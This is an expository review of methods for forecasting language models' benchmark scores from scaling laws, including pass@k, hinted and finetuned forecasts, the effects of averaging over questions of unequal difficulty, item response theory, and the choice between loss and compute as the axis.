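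PassUntil works only on tasks that a model cannot pass by guessing. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses hide the tiny improvements that the method is meant to detect. Open-ended questions can have the same problem. In Emoji Movie, a model must name a film from a row of emojis, and the grader accepts any output that contains the title. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 films because their titles were common words, such as "it", which small models produced by accident about as often as large ones. They also removed 3 of 50 date questions because those 3 required only copying the answer from the text.

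On three of eight tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples, even 100,000 samples were too few to yield a single success from one or two of the smallest models. On the other five, success rose faster than the double-log law allows.

The method keeps the original standard of success but measures how often a randomly sampled answer passes. This rate can differ from the same model's score when it always writes its most likely token. In the earlier example of 27 + 48, the medium model would pass 12% of the time when sampling, although its most likely answer is wrong.

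### Counting any success in k attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 63%. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n samples, more than k, and count the s that pass. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success:

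1 − (n − s choose k)/(n choose k)

This makes better use of the samples than drawing a single group of k.

Raising k moves small models' scores away from zero, but it also changes the shape of the curve. In the five-token example, ten attempts raise the first three accuracies from 0.7%, 8.2% and 28.7% to 6.5%, 57.5% and 96.6%. The negative log of accuracy halves at each step with one attempt, but with ten it falls by a factor of 5 and then by a factor of 16. A question that gives a straight double-log line with one attempt therefore can't also give one with ten.

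*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, another paper led by Schaeffer, measured this effect on the Pythia models, which are small and old but have many saved checkpoints. The team used eight sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 GSM8K problems. For each value of k, it fitted a power law with a floor:

−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

For one attempt, the fitted floor E was about 2. Taken literally, this means that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above exp(−2), or 14%. By 100 attempts, the floor had fallen to about zero, which removes that limit. The exponent α rose from about 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000. A tenfold increase in compute therefore leaves 76% of the distance to the floor with one attempt and 42% with 10,000. The models and problems are the same, so the plateau and the exponent depend partly on the number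 of attempts.

MATH, a set of competition problems, gave different numbers. At 10,000 attempts, the floor was still 0.45, which implies a ceiling of 64%, and the exponent was about 0.58. Krajewski and colleagues made the dependence on k explicit in a law for HumanEval:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

In this law, the slope against log C is α + δ log k, so it changes with the number of attempts, k. When the law was fitted to smaller runs and at most 32 attempts, its predictions of the held-out pass rates were off by 2.8 points on average.

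Schaeffer's team also compared three laws for predicting pass@k, based on compute, on parameters and training tokens separately, and on the probability that the model gives to a reference solution. They removed the highest-compute checkpoints step by step, refitted each law, and noted when its constants began to drift. The table shows how many orders of magnitude below the largest model's compute the fit could stop before the constants drifted. For MATH, the figures refer only to the exponents.

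| Law | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 |
| Parameters and tokens | About 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 for parameters, 1 for tokens |
| Probability of the reference solution | About 5 | 2 |

On GSM8K, all three laws predicted the largest model's performance about equally well, though the reference-solution law was slightly worse than the others when k was large. Its constants were far more stable, reaching their final values with models that used a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but this did not improve its forecasts. To use this law before training a model, a developer would also have to forecast the probability of the reference solution. On MATH, the compute law was more stable than the reference-solution law, and the team does not know why.

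Pass@k needs many samples and a reliable way to check them. Like PassUntil, it fails where guessing works, since random guessing gets 94% of four-option questions right at least once in ten attempts. It suits someone who can generate 100 programs and keep one that passes the tests, but not someone who needs the first answer to be correct. Pass@k and average accuracy can also disagree about which model is better. Van Adrichem and colleagues used both to rank seven weak models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. As the number of attempts used for pass@k rose from five to 50, τ fell from 0.62 to 0.05.

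### Giving the model part of the solution

Hinted scaling laws make the questions easier by a controlled amount and use the results to predict scores on the original questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H that is zero on the original test:

- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a worked solution, without the final answer.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words.
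- *Logit mixing* adds the token scores of a stronger "teacher" model, multiplied by H, to those of the model being tested before each token is sampled.

Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both compute and the level of the hint. In its simplest form, the joint law is a logistic curve:

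Q = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)))

Under this law, a given increase in H has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and that factor is the same for every model. Analysts can therefore measure how accuracy rises by giving small models strong hints, then set H to zero to forecast a large model's accuracy without hints. The full version adds a ceiling, a lower limit and a flat floor, for a total of six constants.

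The best result on Delphi used logit mixing, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the reference solution in the teacher's prompt. A law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the GSM8K accuracy of the 10²³-FLOP model to within 3 percentage points, whereas the standard curve was 13 points too low. The standard curve was too high when it was fitted to only the three smallest models, which suggests that scores near zero barely constrain it.

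Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested four families of finished chat models on Humanity's Last Exam and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi on GSM8K, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of the standard forecasts were far off. For example, the standard curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly every AIME problem. It scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

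These are the strongest results so far for models that score close to zero, because the GSM8K forecast spans a factor of 1,000 in compute. But Delphi is the only one of the five families built as a controlled series, and it has only one model at the largest size. The forecasts also depended on repeated training runs. Across nine choices of which models to fit, logit mixing missed by an average of 3.3 points with three runs at each smaller budget and 10.2 with only the original run. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the forecasts from the other two methods, masking and truncation, partly because masking came out too low on Delphi and truncation too high when the extrapolation went beyond a factor of ten.

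A hint helps with forecasting only if it separates models that tie at zero. Suppose the evaluator gives the model the correct answer with probability H. Accuracy is then H + (1 − H)Q, where Q is the score without hints, so all models with Q = 0 still tie at every value of H. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that hints can't improve the best possible forecast whenever the hinted score is a fixed function of the original one. Such hints only transform the score. To add information, a hint must elicit new behaviour from the model, which changes the metric.

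Hints can also make scores reflect something other than ability. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models sometimes beat larger ones under logit mixing because their preferences between tokens were weaker, so the teacher's scores overrode them more easily. At H = 1, when the two models preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with one 14 times its size. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely corrected the ranking of the models, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem.

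Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem, and logit mixing needs a stronger teacher with the same token vocabulary. Stronger models wrote the solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, and the test kept only the Humanity's Last Exam questions that those models could solve correctly. The method therefore can't yet forecast success on problems that nobody has solved. The hinted scores measure an easier task, but the forecast is for the original task, and researchers can check it against a larger model's score without hints.

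### Finetuning small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, replaced hints with finetuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Finetuning lets weaker models score above chance, and adding more examples lets even weaker models do so. The researchers measured how the point where scores start to rise shifts with the number of examples, then extrapolated back to a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

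They described accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold L₀, and rising in a straight line after that:

Q = B + A × max(L₀ − L, 0)

The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

L₀ = k(log D)^a + c

To predict when ordinary, prompted models begin to score above zero or chance, the analyst fits both formulas together and sets D to the number of examples in the prompt. Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They tested the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

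All four predictions came within 0.1 nats of the measured threshold, but a small difference in nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. For Meta's LLaMA 2, the researchers equate 0.15 nats with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. They also withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the method worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could predict the rise using models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but the other two tasks required at least about half. On GSM8K, an additional prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed.

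The method needs task examples for training and many finetuning runs, often including some on only a few hundred examples. MMLU has no formal training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions. Finetuning can also raise scores without improving the ability being tested. For example, always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues therefore allowed finetuned models a higher floor score than prompted ones.

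The forecast concerns what the original model can do from a prompt, which a finetuned model's score does not measure. It predicts where accuracy starts to rise, not how high it will go. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but no LLaMA 2 model is large enough to test this.

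## Why averaging over unequal questions changes the trend

A benchmark score is an average over questions, but the usual argument for a double-log line concerns a single question. Questions are rarely equally hard, so a trend that holds for each one may not hold for their average. The trend in the average also depends on whether the analyst takes the logarithm before or after averaging.

### The log of an average and the average of logs

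Suppose a test has two questions. A small model answers the easy one correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 0.01% of the time. A larger model does no better on the easy question but answers the hard one correctly ten times as often.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90% | 90% |
| Hard question | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 45.005% | 45.05% |
| −log of average accuracy | 0.798 | 0.797 |
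| Average of −log accuracy | 4.66 | 3.51 |

Average accuracy rises by 0.045 percentage points, which looks like no progress, while the average of −log accuracy falls by a quarter. If the larger model had instead improved on the easy question, from 90% to 99%, average accuracy would have risen by 4.5 points, but the average of −log accuracy would have fallen only from 4.66 to 4.61.

Average accuracy gives equal weight to every percentage point gained, while the average of the logs gives equal weight to every proportional gain and so depends mostly on the hard questions. Reversing the logarithm gives a geometric mean of 0.9% for the smaller model and 3% for the larger, both far below the share of attempts that succeed.

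Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that the step from loss to accuracy is undermined because a scaling law for the answer loss predicts an average of logs, while accuracy is an average of the probabilities themselves. When questions differ only a little, the negative log of the average accuracy is roughly the average loss minus half the variance of the loss across questions. A power law in the loss therefore carries over safely to accuracy only if that variance is small.

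### GPT-4's HumanEval forecast

OpenAI used the average of logs when it forecast GPT-4's programming ability in 2023. Its law for a set of HumanEval problems was

average of −log(pass rate) = A/C^α

Because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once within a large sampling budget. It set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

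OpenAI published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It described the predictions for the other groups as almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It did not explain why. Sorting the problems by how well small models did on them may have contributed, because the easiest group will include some problems that happened to suit those models, and a larger model may not share that advantage.

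Sorting makes the forecast easier to interpret. If three problems have pass rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, their ordinary average is 40% and their geometric mean is 39%, so a forecast of the average log pass rate is nearly a forecast of the average pass rate. Averaging within a group also smooths out irregular problems. OpenAI found a power law for groups of problems, but noted that performance on a single problem occasionally gets worse with scale, which a falling power law cannot describe.

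The exclusions matter more for the average −log pass rate than they would for accuracy. The 15 hardest problems make up 9% of HumanEval, so they can change average accuracy by at most 9 points. But if a small model passed each of them once in a million attempts, they would add about 1.3 to its average −log pass rate. OpenAI hypothesised that the law holds for every problem, but couldn't check it where small models almost never succeed. The published forecast therefore left out the problems on which new abilities would be most informative, and it didn't predict GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

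*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* took the logarithm after averaging rather than before, and its GSM8K forecasts were reliable only across compute gaps of about 30- to 100-fold, compared with OpenAI's 1,000-fold. The models and tasks also differed, so the order of averaging and taking the logarithm may not explain the shorter range. The paper leaves the effect of selecting and sorting problems to future work.

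### Steep curves with a gentle average

Each of the three questions in the next table follows the double-log law with an exponent of 1, so a tenfold increase in compute divides −log accuracy by ten. To reach the same accuracy, the medium question needs 100 times as much compute as the easy one, and the hard question needs 100 times as much as the medium one.

| Compute | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average accuracy | −log of average | Average of −log |
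|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 2.10 | 3,367 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 1.20 | 337 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 0.79 | 33.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 63.5% | 0.45 | 3.37 |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 36.8% | 78.6% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 90.5% | 96.8% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Accuracy on the medium question rises from almost zero to 90% as compute grows a hundredfold. The average rises from 12% to 97% over a 100,000-fold increase, because accuracy starts rising on one question as it levels off on another. A double-log line through the first five averages fits them all to within 3 percentage points. It looks like a scaling law with an exponent of 0.23, although every individual question has an exponent of 1. The line predicts 86% for the last row, which is 11 points too low, because the test has no harder question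 to keep the average down.

A benchmark's exponent therefore depends on how its questions are spaced in difficulty, as well as on how fast models improve. Adding a few harder questions would make the slope gentler for the same models.

In this example, the average of −log accuracy is an exact power law with the right exponent, but nobody could measure it in the smallest model, whose chance of answering the hard question is exp(−10,000). The power law is exact only because all three questions have the same exponent. If the exponents differed, the questions that improve most slowly would come to dominate the average, and the line would flatten. Hu and colleagues prove the same result for a chain of reasoning steps that improve at different rates.

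For that reason, Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the forecasts. They illustrate the problem with two HumanEval tasks and the six model sizes used in their fits. The pass rate on the easier task rose from 0.4% to 80%. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the other three passed 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. Between the 500-million and the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the average pass rate for the two tasks rose by 22 percentage points. The harder task contributed only 0.4 of those points, even though its pass rate rose 13-fold. Once models have mastered the easier task, any further rise in the average must come from the harder one, which has barely affected it so far.

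Fitting each question separately improved three of the four forecasts that Hu and colleagues tested but worsened the one for Emoji Movie. Each question needs its own two constants, estimated from at most six models, and the harder task above has only three usable points. Some questions did not follow the law.

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance grouped similar questions as a compromise between fitting one curve to the whole benchmark and one to each question. They sampled 100 answers per question from each small model and grouped questions whose pass rates rose similarly. They fitted a double-log law to each group, allowing for guessing and a ceiling, and discarded groups that showed too little growth or whose fitted ceiling was too low. They then forecast performance on the remaining groups and used a smooth curve to convert that forecast into a score for the full benchmark. The average error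 was 1.55% for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. The conversion assumes that the discarded questions keep the same relationship to the others in a much larger model. This assumption is least certain for questions that small models can't yet answer.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that averaging the loss over tokens also hides useful signals, and that no simple family of curves covers tasks that improve, level off or get worse. They trained a neural network to extrapolate accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic laws, but it does not provide a formula with interpretable constants.

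### A power law made of exponentials

Averaging can create a power law from curves that don't follow one. The clearest example is repeated sampling, which varies the number of attempts at each question, k, while keeping the model fixed. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that −log of the average pass@k often falls as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is surprising, because the chance that all k attempts fail on a single question with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, faster than any power law. At a success rate of 50%, the chance of failure is 0.2% after 9 attempts and about 10⁻³⁰ after 99.

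If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark, the average chance that all k attempts at a question fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after 9 and 1% after 99. The model quickly solves most of the questions, and those still unsolved after k attempts are roughly the ones with a success rate below 1/k. The trend therefore depends on how many such questions the benchmark contains.

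Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), then −log of the average pass@k falls as k^(−b) for large k. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires a density of that form. The even spread corresponds to b = 1. If b is 0.5, very hard questions are more common than in the even spread, and cutting the remaining failures tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts.

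They checked the explanation with the small Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, and the distribution of success rates had the tail the theorem requires. Most success rates were very low, often with a maximum of only 1% or 10%.

The theorem describes a continuous spread of difficulty, but a real test has a finite number of questions. If the hardest solvable question has a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the power-law decline must become exponential somewhere beyond 10,000 attempts. Questions that the model can never solve would make the curve level off above zero.

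The result also suggests that analysts can forecast better by estimating the distribution of success rates and calculating the curve from it, rather than fitting a line to the benchmark averages. Questions with no successes still help, because analysts can use their number to work out how much of the distribution lies below what the sampling can detect. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method reduced the relative error about tenfold. On the real data, with all samples included, it gave much the same exponents as fitting a line to the averages.

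Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why benchmarks have such a tail. They suggest that designers deliberately include questions of varying difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. They also speculate that pretraining loss could be a sum of many terms that shrink at different rates, with one power law dominating only at large compute. That would justify leaving the smallest models out of a fit, but they did not test this explanation.

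### Easy and hard questions that move in opposite directions

So far, every question has improved with scale, if only slowly. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that some flat benchmark averages instead conceal opposite trends. They tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks on which accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply. Their score for a question is

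−(1 − q)²

where q is again the renormalised probability of the correct option. Unlike the Brier score, this score ignores how the model divides probability among the wrong options, and higher is better.

Wu and Lo ranked questions by difficulty, using the average score of models below the compute threshold where overall accuracy starts to rise sharply. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, that threshold was about 3 × 10²² FLOPs. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so the average barely moved. It began to climb sharply at about the scale where scores on the easiest questions started rising for the second time.

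For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a misleading shortcut. On an MMLU question about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics, the smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the negation and 0.18 to the correct one. But they also gave 0.29 to another wrong option, which missing the negation does not explain. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They did not test either mechanism directly.

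Sorting the questions this way exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard ones, because the small models used for sorting also supply the first part of each curve. If those models were partly guessing, their lucky guesses would end up in the easy group and their unlucky ones in the hard group. Some of the gap would then close among the larger models, which weren't used for sorting, even if ability didn't change. This doesn't readily explain why the curves bend before the larger models begin, but a cleaner test would sort the questions with one set of models and plot the scores of another.

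The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used accuracy, scores on the hardest questions no longer formed a clear U, because they fell to near zero and stayed there. When they used the probability of the correct option without renormalising it, scores on arithmetic and on a set of questions in Persian no longer fell at any scale. They found neither shape under their own score on ARC, HellaSwag and a third task without a sudden rise in accuracy.

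The Slice-and-Sandwich method uses this pattern to forecast the take-off. It fits one polynomial to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only results from models below the take-off point. It then averages the two curves and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, while an ordinary sigmoid fit did not.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Wu and Lo used the accuracy of the larger models to locate the take-off, and someone making a real forecast could not know where to stop the fit. They also chose the polynomials to suit the shapes they had seen. The forecasts worked with a fifth-degree curve for easy questions and a second-degree curve for hard ones, but failed with some higher degrees. With an earlier cutoff on MMLU, the fifth-degree curve also failed.

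### Estimating difficulty and ability together

*Item Response Scaling Laws* adapts a method from human testing, where examiners have long needed to compare people who answered different questions. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

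P = 1/(1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

Suppose d is 1 and a model has an ability of 0. It has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −2 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 2. If its ability rises to 1, the chances become 95% and 27%, so the same gain adds 7 percentage points on the easy question and 15 on the hard one.

The scaling law enters through ability, which the paper takes to be linear in log compute:

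θ = a log C + b

Every question then follows the logit law with its own midpoint and slope, and the benchmark forecast is the average of these curves. The question constants stay fixed across model families, so a new family of models requires fitting only a and b, whereas separate fits would require new constants for every question.

The main experiment used 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. The researchers estimated the question constants from models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question to be as informative as possible about the model being tested. They used the probability of the correct answer, which carries more information than whether the answer was right or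 wrong. In simulations with one constant per question, two test-takers were enough to estimate difficulty accurately from probabilities, compared with at least 64 from right-or-wrong data.

They tested whether extrapolating from smaller models could predict which of two data mixtures would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model. The method matched the best two-stage forecasts on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and beat the alternatives on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They attribute this to questions that are too much alike, since a question gives little information about models far above or below its level. Although similar questions made OpenAI's group averages easier to interpret, they make ability harder to measure from a small sample.

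These results don't show that the method extrapolates accuracy with low error, because models can be ranked correctly even when their predicted scores are wrong. The paper comes closer to testing the predicted curves when it estimates ability from easy questions and uses it to predict the average probability of the correct answer on hard ones. Abilities estimated from ARC-Easy predicted the curve on ARC-Challenge well and had a correlation of 0.99 with abilities estimated from ARC-Challenge. But calibration used other models' answers to the hard questions, so the method can't be used on a new benchmark until someone has collected such answers. Difficulties estimated under one test format also may not apply to another.

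Fitting a logistic curve to each question also requires assuming that one number captures a model's ability, and that accuracy on the question moves in only one direction as ability rises. The curve cannot describe the questions on which Wu and Lo found U-shaped trends, or a programming problem on which models get worse before they recover.

A smaller experiment applied the method to repeated sampling, with 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 samples per question. With only 50 samples per question from each new model, the method estimated the pass@k curve more accurately than direct calculation in nearly every case. But the researchers had first removed questions with extremely low success rates, because these did not help distinguish the models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, those questions determine how pass@k behaves at large k.

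## How often the line holds, and which loss it is drawn against

Whether task scores fall on a line also depends on the horizontal axis. Researchers have used training compute, the loss on some collection of text, and statistics tied to the task itself. The same models can lie on a single curve with one of these axes and on several curves with another.

### Why loss can be a better axis than compute

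A compute axis places two models at the same position if their training took the same number of operations, even if the split between parameters and tokens differed. Suppose the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, but a developer trains a smaller model on 640 tokens per parameter so that it takes less compute to run. If excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.15 in compute, and parameters and tokens matter equally, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the smaller model about 14% more excess loss than the best model with the same compute. It would need about 2.4 times as much training compute to reach the same loss. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, with each ratio giving a separate, parallel straight line on log-log axes.

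If models with equal loss get equal scores, plotting scores against loss merges the lines for different token-to-parameter ratios into one. With a fixed ratio there is only one line, which is why the direct law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* could use compute alone. The version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which covers several ratios, had an average prediction error of 6.4% on held-out runs.

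Plotting scores against loss should also be less sensitive to poor tuning than plotting them against compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted laws to the pretraining losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, after searching for good settings such as the learning rate. No law was visible when four settings were tried at each size, but trying 256 gave an accurate one. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than expected for its compute, so it lies off the line on a plot against compute. On a plot of score against loss, it should stay on the same curve, at a higher loss.

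Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested how far this holds, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related the loss on one text collection, L₁, to the loss on another text or on a test's correct answers, L₂:

L₂ − E₂ = K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ

E₁ and E₂ are the two loss floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. If both excess losses are power laws in compute, the equation follows and κ is the ratio of their exponents. If κ is 2, for example, the excess loss on the answers falls to a quarter when the excess loss on general text halves.

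The team then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer moved it only slightly, and so did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay made almost no difference. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens.

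| Training text | Model | Average loss on five text collections | Average answer loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational value, and C4 is a more general collection of English web pages. The two Llama models, one trained on each dataset, have the same average text loss, but their answer losses differ by 0.74. Much of that gap comes from MMLU, where the answer loss is 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the C4 model does better.

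These results concern answer loss, which leaves out the wrong options and so doesn't determine accuracy. The curve fitted Mamba's answer loss on ARC-Challenge well, even though Mamba's accuracy there never rose above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that some published models lay off the curve, possibly because they use the same weights for their input and output layers. Saunshi and colleagues (2024) had found that gradually adding layers during training changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

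### Equal loss, unequal ability

A loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss but be good at different kinds of text. Suppose a text collection is 90% prose and 10% code. Model A has a loss of 3.0 on the prose and 1.0 on the code, while model B has 2.9 and 1.9. Both average 2.80, but model A is far better at code. Models trained on the same text usually have similar strengths, which may be why Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves hold when the training text is fixed.

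Loss on general text can be a poor predictor of benchmark accuracy when models come from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compared 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The rank correlation between loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and benchmark accuracy averaged only 0.36. The models differed in their later training as well as their pretraining text, so differences in pretraining text alone may not explain the weak correlation.

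Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, produced unequal abilities with the text held fixed. They used artificial text whose true word probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the loss floor exactly and could train models until they nearly reached it. The models learned to fill in masked words rather than to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues found three ways to get different task performance at almost the same loss:

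- They kept training after the loss had stopped falling, and task accuracy continued to rise.
- They trained larger models, which did better on the tasks than smaller ones.
- They added a training objective designed to spoil task performance without raising the loss, and the resulting models did worse than normally trained ones.

They trace the differences to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Among models with the same loss, the flatter ones did better. They also prove that the usual method of training on small random batches of text tends towards flat solutions when the loss is near its minimum.

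The experiment has limited bearing on scores from prompted models. Two models at the loss floor assign the same probabilities to the masked words, so a test that read its answers from those probabilities, on the same kind of text, would score them equally. The differences appeared when Liu and colleagues finetuned the models or trained a simple classifier on their internal activations, so the result is a stronger warning for anyone who uses pretraining loss to predict how well a model will finetune. They also say reaching the floor on real, large-scale text currently takes too much compute.

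### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Models with equal loss can have equal scores even if the relationship between loss and score isn't a straight line. For example, the score could fall and then rise as loss improves. Lourie and colleagues therefore examined the shape of the relationship, using the published results of Gadre and colleagues' models on all 46 tasks in that study. They sorted the tasks into six classes.

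| Class | What happens to the score as loss falls | Formula that might still describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Improves along a line after a simple transformation of the loss | Exponential in loss |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then climbs in an S-curve | Logit or double logarithm |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Broken power law |
| Inverse | Gets worse | A falling version of a simple law |
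| Noisy | Improves, with a lot of scatter | A simple law with a wide margin of error |
| Trendless | Shows no clear pattern | None |

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable, even though Gadre and colleagues had forecast the average over many tasks accurately.

The count depends on judgement. Lourie and colleagues illustrate each class with example graphs but give no numerical cut-off, such as a minimum R², for calling a curve predictable or noisy, so another reader might classify several tasks differently. The classification is also based on one family of formulas. A breakthrough task counts as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, but an analyst who fitted a logistic curve to the whole range might call it regular.

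The 46 tasks are also not a random sample of what people want from language models. They come from one evaluation package and include many small BIG-Bench tasks, as well as two versions of HellaSwag that differ in the number of worked examples in the prompt. Even if they were a random sample, 18 out of 46 would be compatible with a true share from about 26% to 54%.

Gadre and colleagues had left 29 of the tasks out of their main analysis because small models scored too close to chance, so some of the irregular curves probably show scores hovering around chance. That can't explain all the irregular curves, since CommonsenseQA was among the 17 tasks they kept and its curve was still nonmonotonic.

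Lourie and colleagues classified the curves using all the models, so their 39% doesn't measure how well fits to the smaller models would predict the larger ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* nevertheless cites it as evidence that most such scaling laws fail to extrapolate. A curve in the predictable class could still give a poor forecast, and a noisy one could forecast well enough for someone who needs only a rough figure.

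### Changing the text behind the loss

To compare models trained on different corpora, an analyst has to measure their loss on some common text. Lourie and colleagues showed how much the choice of text can matter, using two training corpora, C4 and RedPajama, and two texts for measuring the loss, C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | At equal loss on C4 text | At equal loss on code |
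|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two corpora give the same curve | Models trained on C4 look much better |
| CoQA | Models trained on RedPajama look better | Models trained on C4 look better |

CoQA tests whether a model can answer a series of questions about a passage. Each model has the same score in both columns, but the columns differ in which models count as having equal loss. C4 contains very little code, while RedPajama contains a lot. A model trained on C4 therefore has to model English much better than a RedPajama model does before it can match that model's loss on code, so comparing the two at equal code loss makes C4 look better than it is.

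The reversal would mislead someone who read the graph as a ranking of corpora. A developer choosing between corpora usually has a fixed compute budget and can compare the scores of models trained with equal compute, without using text loss. Loss is still useful for forecasting scores if each corpus has its own curve.

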